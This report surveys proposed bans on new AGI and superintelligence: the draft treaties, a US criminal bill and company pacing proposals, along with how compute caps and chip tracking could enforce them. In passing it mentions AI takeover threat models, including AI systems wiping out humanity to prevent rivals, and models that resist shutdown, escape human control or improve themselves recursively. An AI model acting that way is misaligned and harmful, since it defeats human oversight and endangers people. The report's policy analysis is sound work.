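# Bans on creating new AGI systems: how they would be enforced and whether they would slow AI development

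## What it means to ban new AGI, and how the effect would be counted

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that performs at human level across essentially all cognitive work, such as research, programming, planning and legal argument. A ban on new AGI would forbid anyone to create such a system. Since 2023 researchers, politicians and employees of AI companies have called for a ban or milder measures, and a few groups have drafted legal texts. As of early December 2026 no country appears to have a law in force that bans training the most advanced models, so the evidence on whether a ban would slow AI development is indirect. The answer also depends heavily on what "slow" means. A law might reduce the number of new systems without slowing their improvement, or reduce both and still barely change the chance that somebody builds AGI next year.

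### The terms

A ban that names only superintelligence can also amount to a ban on AGI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, describes superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to come first, but their proposal would halt progress before then because an AGI able to do AI research could produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

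A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. That level keeps rising, so a rule about "frontier models" covers different systems each year unless its drafters define the term by a fixed threshold.

It is hard for an inspector to check whether a model is "human level", so one option is to regulate an input to training instead. A developer trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, using examples. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. A compute cap is a legal limit on that total. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs approval and monitoring, and anything smaller is unrestricted. The cap is low enough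 that a developer could not lawfully retrain the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which by their figures took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute it takes to reach dangerous capabilities, which is one reason they set their compute threshold so low. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, favours thresholds based on capability. OpenAI would rely mainly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, which it considers the closest measure it has to an IQ for models.

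A pause is meant to end, either on a set date or once certain conditions are met. A ban has no fixed end date, but it can also come with conditions for lifting it, so the boundary between the two is blurry. Scher and colleagues want their halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. If nobody can say when or whether the conditions will be met, a pause is a ban for most practical purposes.

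A lock-in regime, the widest of these terms, is any arrangement that fixes the set of advanced AI systems in existence and prevents new ones. States can impose one by law or treaty. It could also arise through dominance, if the first AGI, or the company or government that owns it, became powerful enough to stop everyone else from building another. Scher and colleagues mention a version in which AI systems deliberately wipe out humanity to prevent people from making powerful competitors. A state can act before any AGI exists and so lower the chance that one appears, whereas dominance begins with the first AGI and could block only later ones.

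### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public, verifiable and binding on every key developer, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The letter did not call for "a pause on AI development in general". It had 31,810 signatures by August 2026. On 22 October 2025 the institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, released the much shorter and more drastic *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More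 than 71,000 people had signed it by late July 2026. Signatories interpreted it differently. One, writing in Asia Times, took it as a call for a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, saw it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures and called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. This report counts it as a ban because it has no end date, but Russell is right that its effect depends on the two conditions.

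In 2026 people inside the companies also called for limits, though mostly weaker ones than a ban. On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Its central request was that the US government support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (Willison, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they wanted those tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went a step further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian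 states might then build AI first. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 instead of stopping. After reading the sequel, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 rather than 50. Some politicians also want a halt. In February Lord Hunt, a former British minister, urged Britain to lead the way towards an international moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, according to Mint's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026). President Trump, however, rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the United Nations in September, according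 to Aguirre's (2026) statement for the Future of Life Institute.

AI companies have continued to release frontier models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models released by Google between mid-October and 18 November 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software commentator's blog. Amodei writes that AI is surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain". He also writes that today's systems cannot yet build their own successors without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future. AI research is cognitive work, so on the definition above those systems fall short of AGI. People disagree about how far short they fall. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced on 22 November that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent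 Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, while OpenAI's statement eight days later still places superintelligence in the future. These assessments all come from companies that sell AI or from their executives, and outsiders can check only some of what they claim.

### Three quantities a ban could change

The creation rate is the number of new frontier models per year. It is harder to count than it looks because there is no agreed rule on how different a model must be to count as new. For example, it is unclear how many of the four models Google released in about five weeks in the autumn should count.

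The speed of capability growth is how much more the best systems can do after a year. One measure is the length of the coding tasks that AI agents can complete. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

The hazard is the chance per year that someone creates the first AGI, given that nobody has yet. Nobody can observe it directly, but forecasts give a rough idea of its size. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research, a milestone close to AGI, run from 2028 to 2033. If the hazard were constant from the end of 2025, a median three years away would correspond to about 21% a year, and a median eight years away to about 8%.

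A ban can change one of these measures without changing another. For example, Tech Trenches, citing a post by Amodei, reports that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. The public saw fewer new models during those months, but the system and its capabilities already existed inside the company. Someone counting releases would have recorded a slowdown that had not happened at the frontier.

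A ban on new training runs could open a similar gap. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements come increasingly from work done after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power to produce an answer. If a law stopped every new initial training run but allowed this later work, the creation rate could fall to nearly zero while existing models kept improving. A compute cap has a related weakness. Scher and colleagues note that the capability achievable with a given amount of training compute rises rapidly as algorithms and data improve, so they would restrict some research as well as the size of training runs.

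Conversely, a rule can slow capability growth without forbidding any model. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, separate a self-improving system from the levels he fears. On that assumption, the 14-day wait would add 84 days and the proposed legal wait would add 360 to 540, but neither would prevent any of the six generations from being built.

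The hazard, meaning the chance that AGI is produced in a given year, also depends on how far the field is from AGI. A field that is improving slowly but is just short of the threshold may carry much more risk this year than one that is improving quickly but has a long way to go. So a late ban could halve the speed of progress, and the hazard could still be higher the year after the ban than the year before.

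### Five developers: an illustration

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the difference between stopping, slowing and displacing development. Suppose five developers are trying to build AGI, and each independently has a 10% chance of succeeding in any given year. The chance that all five fail in one year is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the hazard, meaning the chance that at least one succeeds that year, is 41%. Over five years there are 25 such attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^25, or 93%.

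If a ban stops three of the five and the other two carry on as before, the annual hazard falls to 1 − 0.9^2, or 19%, and the five-year chance falls to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. The chance of a first AGI passes one half after about three years and three months, compared with about 16 months without the ban. The ban therefore slows development, delaying the median arrival by about two years, but AGI within five years is still more likely than not.

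| Case | First AGI within one year | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| No ban, five developers at 10% each | 41% | 93% |
| Ban stops three, two continue at 10% | 19% | 65% |
| Ban stops three, the other two rise to 15% | 28% | 80% |
| Ban stops three, the other two rise to 23% | 41% | 93% |
| Ban stops all five and nobody new starts | 0% | 0% |

Only the last row shows stopping, which requires every developer to halt and no newcomer to begin. The two rows above it show displacement. When three of the five developers close, their engineers, chips, investors and customers may go to the two that remain. If that raises each remaining developer's yearly chance of reaching AGI from 10% to 15%, the ban loses part of its effect. At about 23%, the ban loses all of its effect, because AGI is as likely as it was with five developers. New entrants in countries outside the ban would offset it in the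 same way.

Scher and colleagues insist on a global agreement because AI development could move across borders. They estimate that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up with the American frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both halted without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest actor might take a couple of years to catch up. Freedom Bunker reports a similar estimate from Amodei, who puts American laboratories rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. These estimates cover only the time needed to reach the present frontier, and the further distance to AGI or superintelligence is unknown.

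Assuming that developers are independent also makes the ban look more effective than it would be, because developers read the same papers, buy the same chips and hire from one another. In the extreme case, all five are waiting for one missing idea that has a 10% chance of turning up each year, and all of them would use it at once. The hazard is then 10% whether there are five developers or two, so a ban that closes three of them has no effect on the date.

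## The bans drafted so far and where they draw the line

The bans drafted so far differ in what they forbid. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states outlaw AI systems that take more than a fixed amount of compute to develop. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues uses the same figure for training and would also restrict research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Sanders and Casar, would make building superintelligence a crime in the US. On 30 November 2026, Amodei and OpenAI each proposed milder limits. None of these proposals is in force. The two treaties are drafts by researchers outside government, the American text is a bill, and the companies' proposals are outlines with few numbers.

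| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who must comply | Penalty | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Building, possessing or using AI above 10^24 FLOP; AGI and superintelligence at any size | States that join, and developers in them | None specified; states report suspects to the UN Security Council | When an international agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
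| Scher and colleagues | Training above 10^24 FLOP; further training of older models above 10^23; research that advances frontier AI | States that join, and developers in them; outsiders lose access to AI chips | Sanctions, and if necessary action to disrupt a project | When methods for making superintelligence safe have a long record of success; details left open |
| Sanders and Casar | Developing or deploying superintelligence; developing advanced AI during a pause | Any person or entity | Up to 20 years in prison; the "corporate death penalty" for companies | Ban: no end given. Pause: when a new regulator has its rules and reviews in place |
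| Amodei | Using a much more capable model to improve its successors for 60 to 90 days; passing capability thresholds without matching safety progress | Frontier companies | Regulators may block training, internal use or release | The wait expires unless an agency extends it; thresholds depend on safety progress |
| OpenAI | Superintelligence too far above human ability; passing capability thresholds without adequate safeguards | Frontier developers, through shared standards | The two principles name none | Limits loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |

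### Two treaties with the same cap

Both treaties set their main limit at 10^24 FLOP, but they treat existing models differently. Under Miotti's treaty, each state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the limit, for both civilian and military purposes. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A state that adopted Miotti's wording today would have to take all of them out of service, including DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. Scher and colleagues think it is not feasible to stop people using models whose weights are already public, so they would let people keep them. Their agreement would instead limit further training of any model that existed before it came into force to 10^23 FLOP.

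This lower limit is meant to stop developers from improving old models when they can no longer train new ones. It covers fine-tuning, which adapts a model to particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. It does not cover methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as writing better prompts or giving the model more time to work on each answer.

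The limit also applies to each training "run", but the definition of a run does not settle whether many small runs count as one large one. Scher and colleagues would allow anyone to keep up to 16 H100 chips, a widely used Nvidia model, outside monitored facilities. Each chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second, so 16 of them at full speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week. Runs below that size need no approval. In a year the owner could do about fifty such runs on the same existing model, for a total of five times the limit for further training. Training a new model to the full 10^24 FLOP on those chips would take about two years, which is why the drafters consider small clusters a minor risk.

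Even the unit of computation needs a careful definition. Miotti defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do much of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, and a company could argue that these operations don't count towards the cap. Scher and colleagues prevent this by using either the total converted to 16-bit operations or the unconverted number of operations, whichever is higher.

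Both treaties regulate a band of smaller systems below the cap. Miotti's band starts at 10^21 FLOP, and developers and users above that level must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as risk assessments and outside audits. Scher and colleagues' band starts at 10^22 FLOP and has much stricter rules. A developer must report the run in advance and give inspectors access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and the agreement's technical body can halt the run if the model shows worrying abilities. The technical body can also grant exemptions, even above 10^24 FLOP, for activities it considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety evaluations.

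The drafts differ most over research. Miotti expects better algorithms to make dangerous AI possible with less compute, so he would have states review the cap at least once a year and lower it. Scher and colleagues think this would eventually fail. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep up, states would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year, until ordinary home computers could exceed it. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try, so they would prohibit research that advances general AI models or undermines ways of checking compliance.

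They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope to do little damage outside AI but accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad" within the field. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden work. That makes the restriction easier to police, but it also means a government would have to track what particular scientists are working on.

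### Who would decide, and when the treaties would end

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would give most of the power to an executive council, which would start with two members, the United States and China, and could admit others. The council could act only by unanimous agreement, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Neither country could be outvoted, but if they disagreed about tightening the cap, the old cap would stay in place while algorithms improved.

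The drafters think the two countries could bring in nearly everyone else, partly because states that stay out would lose access to AI chips and the means to make them. Taiwan is an awkward case because it produces most of the world's AI chips and its international status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement for nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but it says it is bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors.

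Miotti's treaty needs much less agreement to begin. It takes effect 60 days after a second state ratifies it, so two countries with no AI industry could bring it into force without affecting frontier AI development. A member can leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. The treaty relies on an international agency to check compliance, adjust the limits and decide when to lift the moratorium. That agency does not exist yet, and members promise only to negotiate in good faith about creating it.

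The agency could lift the ban if there were "compelling evidence" that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti would also have the agency research highly powerful AI, so the body that judges whether AGI is safe might be the one that wants to build it.

Scher and colleagues give more specific conditions for ending their agreement, although they leave the details open. They suggest that research on alignment, or methods for making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, should first have a years-long record of success. Experts should also agree that the methods work on superintelligence, and governments should have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems. A globally monitored project would then develop the technology cautiously. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues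 say that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, so they want an agreement that can last for decades.

They do not expect governments to accept all this at once. In their assessment, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore propose building up to the agreement in stages, starting with measures that make each country's AI work more transparent and build confidence between countries. States have usually reached arms control agreements this way. Governments could start before they are willing to accept a cap, but the early stages would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

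### A criminal ban in the United States

Sanders and Casar propose a law without waiting for a treaty, and they define the banned systems by their abilities. According to their official summary, the ban covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

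Despite its title, the bill would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, because its definition includes systems that only match human performance. It may also cover less capable systems, because they have to match humans only across a broad range of cognitive work, not essentially all of it. Today's best models can already write software, answer legal questions and solve hard mathematical problems, so a prosecutor could argue that some of them qualify. A company would reply that they still fail at many things an ordinary employee can do. The summary gives no test for settling this. The answer matters for models already in use, because the bill would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

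Precise wording matters more because the penalties are severe. People who try to violate or get around the prohibitions could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids, so a ban could fail in court if engineers cannot tell whether its definition covers their models.

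Besides the ban, the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until the new agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers could then resume under supervision. The agency would have cabinet rank and an advisory board of experts. It would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist a shutdown command or carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up the agency, so a slow or hostile administration could prolong it without any new decision by Congress.

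An American law would not bind a laboratory in China or Europe. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore make it US policy to seek international agreements, coordinate with allies, and use measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. The bill was still a proposal on 30 November, when Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, promoted it as an answer to Amodei's essay. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," he wrote, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

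### The companies' proposals of 30 November

Amodei rejects a ban, but his outline for legislation would give the state power to stop a particular model. Under the outline, as described in Diario TI's Spanish-language article *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, frontier companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model, start using one internally, or release one. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers involving biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, much as supervisors do in banks.

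Amodei's speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better successor without human involvement and the successor does the same. The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would apply to a much more capable model. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. He calls the rule a "control rod", after the rods that slow the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

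Häggström's estimate that a 60-day wait would add 360 days over six generations assumed that each wait adds its full length to the schedule. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find a much smaller effect using a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day version delays it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working during the wait with the best AI model they already have, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on one uncertain model of how AI research speeds up, but the explanation is plausible. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this estimate, his rule would provide about a third of a year.

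The wording also leaves loopholes. If the wait applies only to a "much more capable" model, a company could train a series of slightly better ones and use each immediately. Anthropic's voluntary version applies to each model that "advances the frontier" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). That would cover small improvements too, but someone would have to decide what counts as an advance. The exemption for safety work raises a similar problem, because research that makes a model more reliable can also make it more capable.

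Amodei's other main limit is on capability. Diario TI reports that he would prefer to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than cap compute. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei suggests no values for them. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the outline but doubts that it would bind a company determined to evade it. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that would be hard for such a company to game. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would get ahead is an argument against a unilateral pause, but a much weaker one against a treaty that China also obeys.

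OpenAI comes closer to a ban in principle. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes their fear that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They also say developers must show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The company would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). But these limits would restrict how intelligent superintelligence becomes, whereas Scher and colleagues want to prevent it from appearing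 until it is safe.

OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of those probabilities. A model that gives the correct word a probability of one in ten every time scores 10, and a perfect predictor scores 1. Perplexity is practical because a developer can track it during training and stop when it reaches an agreed level.

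Perplexity may not measure what a regulator cares about. The score depends on the test text and on how the model divides words into pieces, so companies would need a common test. A model can also get better at long tasks, through later training or by working longer on each answer, without getting much better at predicting ordinary text. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. OpenAI's two principles don't include a number for that threshold, so nobody can yet say which models it would stop.

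### Banning a result or the steps towards it

A law that forbids only the dangerous result its drafters want to prevent may come too late. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, and a system that met the definition would already exist. A government would then have to control how people run the system as well as how they train new ones, which the drafters expect to require more invasive measures. The definition in Sanders and Casar's bill has the same problem, although the bill partly addresses it by covering systems that someone could easily modify to reach the forbidden level.

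One alternative is to ban a purpose, as an international protocol on blinding lasers does by prohibiting the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Scher and colleagues consider this too weak for AI because a developer might create superintelligence by accident while trying to build something more modest. They propose a legal presumption that anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Nobody would then have to prove what the system can do or what its builder intended.

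So the agreement depends mostly on the limits themselves. A developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long, so it can estimate the training compute before it starts. This lets a state forbid the run before any dangerous system exists. But compute is only a rough guide to danger. A large model that only controls cars may exceed the cap, while a small one trained with a better algorithm may stay below it and be far more dangerous. Developers might also find an approach to AI that needs much less compute than today's methods, in which case the drafters say their agreement would not be robust.

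Drafters can close some of these gaps, but each fix makes the law more complicated than the simple number it started with. Exempting harmless models requires a licensing authority to decide which models are harmless. To account for better algorithms, the law has to prohibit some research and list approved techniques. The definition of AI also has to be broad, because a ban on machine learning alone would encourage researchers to look for other methods. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers.

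Capability thresholds, which Amodei and OpenAI prefer, avoid some of these problems because they would leave a large but harmless model alone and could catch a small dangerous one. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate capability directly, but they use compute because nobody can confidently predict what an AI will be able to do before it is trained. Regulators could instead test a model repeatedly during training and stop the training at a threshold well below the dangerous level. This would work if abilities grow gradually enough for the tests to catch them, but it would fail if a model gained a dangerous ability between two tests, or if users later found a way to get much more out of it than the testers had.

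One objection to all these proposals is that nobody can yet specify what should be banned. The drafters largely concede this, and Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses. They respond by setting the limits low, because a cap that is too high could be catastrophic, and keeping them adjustable. They also point out that states often use numerical limits to avoid arguments about wording. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, for example, limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a kiloton is a fixed amount of explosive energy, while a given number of FLOP produces a more capable model as algorithms improve.

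The objection is strongest against a law like the one Sanders and Casar propose, because a company could break it without being able to tell. Under a compute cap, the company knows the limit, but the limit may be too low or too high. If dangerous AI takes 10^26 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 forbids many harmless models, including some that people already use. If 10^23 is enough, the cap allows dangerous AI to be built, unless the inspectors who have to approve runs of that size recognise the danger in time.

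## How a ban would be enforced

Most plans for enforcing a ban begin with hardware, because inspectors can approve or refuse a training run only if they know about the chips it would use. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. A government can count, move or switch off these chips, but it has no such control over an algorithm, which a researcher can email to a colleague.

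Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split the work of controlling chips into finding existing chips, bringing new ones under supervision, and making sure that supervised chips do nothing forbidden. They compared eight proposals and found much more detail about supervising known chips than about finding hidden ones, which is where they expect an agreement to fail first. A ban like the one Scher and colleagues drafted also needs a way to police research and a response to states that refuse to comply.

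Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready the main tools were.

| Task | No technical obstacle | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments through makers and distributors; inspecting data centres | Gathering chips in declared data centres | Chips that report their own location |
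| Controlling factories | Watching for new factories; shutting factories in a way that rivals can check | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting factories | Checking that new chips contain the required controls |
| Controlling use | Setting compute limits; controls on a whole data centre, such as kill switches | Deciding which data centres to monitor; chips that can run models but not train them | Usage controls built into chips; monitoring by software; monitoring home computers |
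| Policing research | Tracking key researchers; protecting whistleblowers | Defining the forbidden research; watching researchers' work | AI systems that audit developers |

These ratings are preliminary and cover only the technology. For example, tracking every leading researcher requires no new technology, but many of them would object to being tracked.

### A supply chain with few suppliers

Chips are a convenient point of control because so few companies can make the best ones. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. It gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.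 A government that controlled any of these steps could hold up production of advanced AI chips.

The machines are also easier to track than the chips. An EUV machine travels in containers that fill 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a $400 million sale is much easier to trace than a $40,000 one. A country that wanted to build its own machines would first have to master the optics and lasers, which come from specialised suppliers.

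China's attempts to do without foreign suppliers give some idea of how strong this control is. According to PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make AI chips without EUV machines by 2024, but it was about three years behind and many of its chips were defective. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs parts from abroad. So control of the supply chain can hold back a large and determined country for years, though perhaps not forever. This control might also weaken if manufacturing spreads to more companies, or if someone finds a way to make AI chips without huge factories, a possibility that *The Closing Window* (2026) calls speculative.

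### Finding the chips that already exist

Nobody has published a complete list of the world's AI chips. The most detailed public count that Koopmanschap and Barten use comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Epoch estimates that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traces 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China and about 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch has identified the data centres that house just 15% of the total, although it looked only for large ones.

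Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining chips, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could therefore have roughly a million chips at most. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A million missing chips would still be enough for several such projects, although they probably belong to many different owners.

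Fithian is more optimistic about finding AI chips. They are expensive, and American businesses report expensive equipment to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions, so the chips leave sales and tax records. These records would help the US government find chips in America, but they would do much less to convince China that the US had found them all. Scher and colleagues expect each country to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they don't want to rely on voluntary declarations. They would combine compulsory reporting with sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice.

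Satellite images help mainly with large sites. In one open-source test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program recognised every data centre in its sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power needed for 10,000 H100 chips. It missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, since the test was a single public project with few small sites in its sample. Data centres would be harder to find if their operators deliberately concealed them, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden facilities with the capacity of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

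Whether satellite monitoring is good enough depends on what the ban is trying to prevent. Running at 40% of their top speed, 10,000 H100s would pass Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so satellites alone couldn't enforce a limit that low. They would be far more useful to a government that only wanted to prevent models more powerful than today's. Astra's training would have taken about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the cap, if its 100,000 chips were as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of their top speed for five months. The real figure is probably higher because newer chips are faster. A low cap leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous, but it makes the inspectors' job much harder.

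### Tracking new chips, or not making them

New chips are easier to control than old ones because inspectors can track them from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow every AI chip through manufacturing, testing and packaging until it was installed at a monitored site. Governments would normally refuse to let chips leave the system, and they would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. If this worked, the search for old chips would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began.

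Parts of such a system exist. Manufacturers keep shipping records, and the United States requires export licences for some advanced chips. But a licence system for deciding who may buy a chip doesn't necessarily show where the chip is two years later. Licensing also depends on current government policy. In December 2025 President Trump decided to approve licences for certain advanced chips, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026).

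Engineers have designed chips that would do some of the tracking themselves. One type would need a regular licence signal to keep working, so an authority could disable a chip found in the wrong country by withholding the signal. These controls would spread slowly. According to a source quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and new AI chips take longer still to replace old ones.

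The longer an agreement is delayed, the more chips inspectors would have to find. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing capacity would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030. Chips made before an agreement might then be a small share of the total, but Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

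A simpler approach is to stop making AI chips altogether. Barnett and colleagues outline a moratorium on production, which rival states could verify because chip factories are few, large and use a lot of electricity. *We need a hardware moratorium now* supports the idea for the same reason, arguing that chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* goes further and proposes getting rid of the factories as well as the chips. These factories also make processors for phones and laptops, so closing them completely would do damage well beyond AI.

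In return, states would have much longer to react if someone broke the agreement. Scher and colleagues would let existing chips stay in use so that people could keep using today's AI, and they accept the risk that a country that openly abandoned their agreement could build superintelligence quickly. If the world had instead decommissioned its AI chips and the supply chain behind them, they think the same country might need a decade or more just to rebuild the infrastructure.

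### Sixteen chips and the monitored sites

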